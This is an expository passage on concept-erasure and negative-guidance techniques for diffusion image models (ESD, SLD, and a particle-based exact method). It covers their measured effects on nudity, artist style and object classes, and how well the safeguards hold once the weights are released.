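Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains a similar correction into the model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start with the name of a concept $c$ and need no example images. The model in training generates partly denoised images of the concept. A frozen copy then predicts each one's velocity with and without the concept's name, and the model learns to match

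$$v_\theta(x_t;\,t,c) \;\longleftarrow\; v_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. After 1,000 small updates, the concept's name leads the model away from the concept. Images take no more computation than before.

How widely the erasure applies depends on which weights are trained. Training only the layers that read the prompt (ESD-x) mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. Training the other layers (ESD-u) suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which suits erasing nudity.

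A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 from the ESD-u version, with one image generated for each prompt from the SLD study. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had used 150,000 GPU-hours to retrain the model on filtered data, produced 417. These counts cover only nudity, so they aren't comparable with SLD's 39% and 9%.

Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated images:

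| Strength $\eta$ | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | – | – | 14.50 |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | – |

FID improved slightly at $\eta = 1$, possibly because the real photographs used for comparison contain no nudity. Erasing whole classes of objects degraded other content more. Averaged over ten classes, a classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing "church" worked poorly and sometimes removed only the crosses.

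ESD-x removed artists' styles better than SLD. Thirteen people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image was by a given artist. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, compared with 1.12 after ESD-x and 2.00 with SLD.

Neither SLD nor ESD uses a separate reward model, but ESD's target is still a reward-tilted distribution. ESD aims to divide each image's probability by $p(c \mid x)^\eta$, where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept $c$. This is the same as tilting by the reward $-\log p(c \mid x)$ with $\lambda = \eta$. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explicitly treats concept erasure in flow models as reward optimisation.

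### Exact negative guidance

ESD's target changes the relative probabilities even of images that almost certainly don't show the concept. If one image has a 1% chance of showing it and another has a 0.1% chance, the target with $\eta = 1$ multiplies the second image's probability relative to the first by ten. This may be one reason why ESD disturbs unrelated images.

In October 2026, Takagi and Sugiyama proposed a different target in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026):

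$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\big(1 - p(c \mid x)\big)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this changes the relative odds of the same two images by less than 1%. An image that certainly shows the concept gets a probability of zero. To sample from the target, they use a particle method:

1. Move the particles with an existing form of negative guidance, such as SLD.
2. Train a small classifier during generation to estimate $p(c \mid x)$ for each particle.
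3. Weight the particles by the target, correcting for the guidance in the first step.
4. Resample when a few particles hold most of the weight.

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the samples approach the target as the numbers of particles and training examples grow, provided that the classifier can represent the true probabilities. Ordinary negative guidance has no such guarantee. In a test with twelve clusters of points, three of them unwanted, negative guidance reduced the average probability of an unwanted point from 25% to 2%, but concentrated the rest in a few of the permitted clusters. The new method reduced it to 1% and covered all nine permitted clusters.

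They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt for a café terrace under a starry sky, which often produces an imitation of Van Gogh. With 128 particles, a style detector gave the images an average Van Gogh probability of 0.235, and their FID was better than with SLD alone. With 64 particles, the probability was 0.276 and the FID was worse (33.5 instead of 28.1).

For comparison, generating images without negative guidance and keeping the quarter that looked least like Van Gogh's work gave a probability of 0.238. A service with a good detector might therefore do as well by making about four times as many images and discarding most of them, though the same detector filtered and scored the images, which favours the filter. The particle method has to run a large batch even when the user wants one picture. The tests covered only artistic style and classes of objects, so the method's effect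 on unsafe content is unknown.

### After the weights are public

SLD is part of the code around the model, so it is absent when someone runs the downloaded weights with other software. ESD changes the weights themselves, so its effect remains when they are copied. For this reason, Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users couldn't circumvent ESD even with access to the weights. But later studies, from 2023 to 2026, find that erased concepts can often be recovered. These include *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) and some of the studies reviewed in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024).

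*Erased but Recoverable* adds that research on erasure has mostly measured how well a method suppresses a concept and preserves other images, and has paid little attention to whether the suppression lasts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes preventive training, which some developers use to try to make a model harder to adapt for unwanted uses. But a weight edit offers little protection if people can still get the original model, as they can with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

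Both safeguards are more dependable in a service that the developer controls, because users can't replace the code or the weights. SLD is easier to adjust there, since the operator can change the list of concepts immediately and set a different strength for each audience, such as a higher one for children than for professional artists. ESD needs new training for each change but adds no computation per image. It also suits step-distilled models with guidance trained into their weights, which may no longer provide the separate predictions that SLD needs.

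Even in an open release, a safeguard that is on by default protects people who don't want unsafe images. Only 1.5% of the prompts in the SLD study contained toxic language, yet Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images for many of the others. A filter for offensive words would miss most of these prompts. The study's 39% rate of inappropriate images doesn't apply to everyday use, because Schramowski and colleagues chose prompts associated with unsafe content. They also urge developers to disclose which content their models suppress.

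One safeguard can catch what another misses. SLD combined with Stable Diffusion 2.0's filtered training data worked better than either alone, and Schramowski and colleagues recommend also checking finished images in sensitive applications. In the ESD test, 134 of 4,703 images, or 2.8%, still showed nudity. Adding a checker that normally misses one in ten such images would reduce this to about 0.3% of all images, if its mistakes were unrelated to ESD's. The true figure would probably be higher, because an image that shows a concept in an unusual way may get past both.
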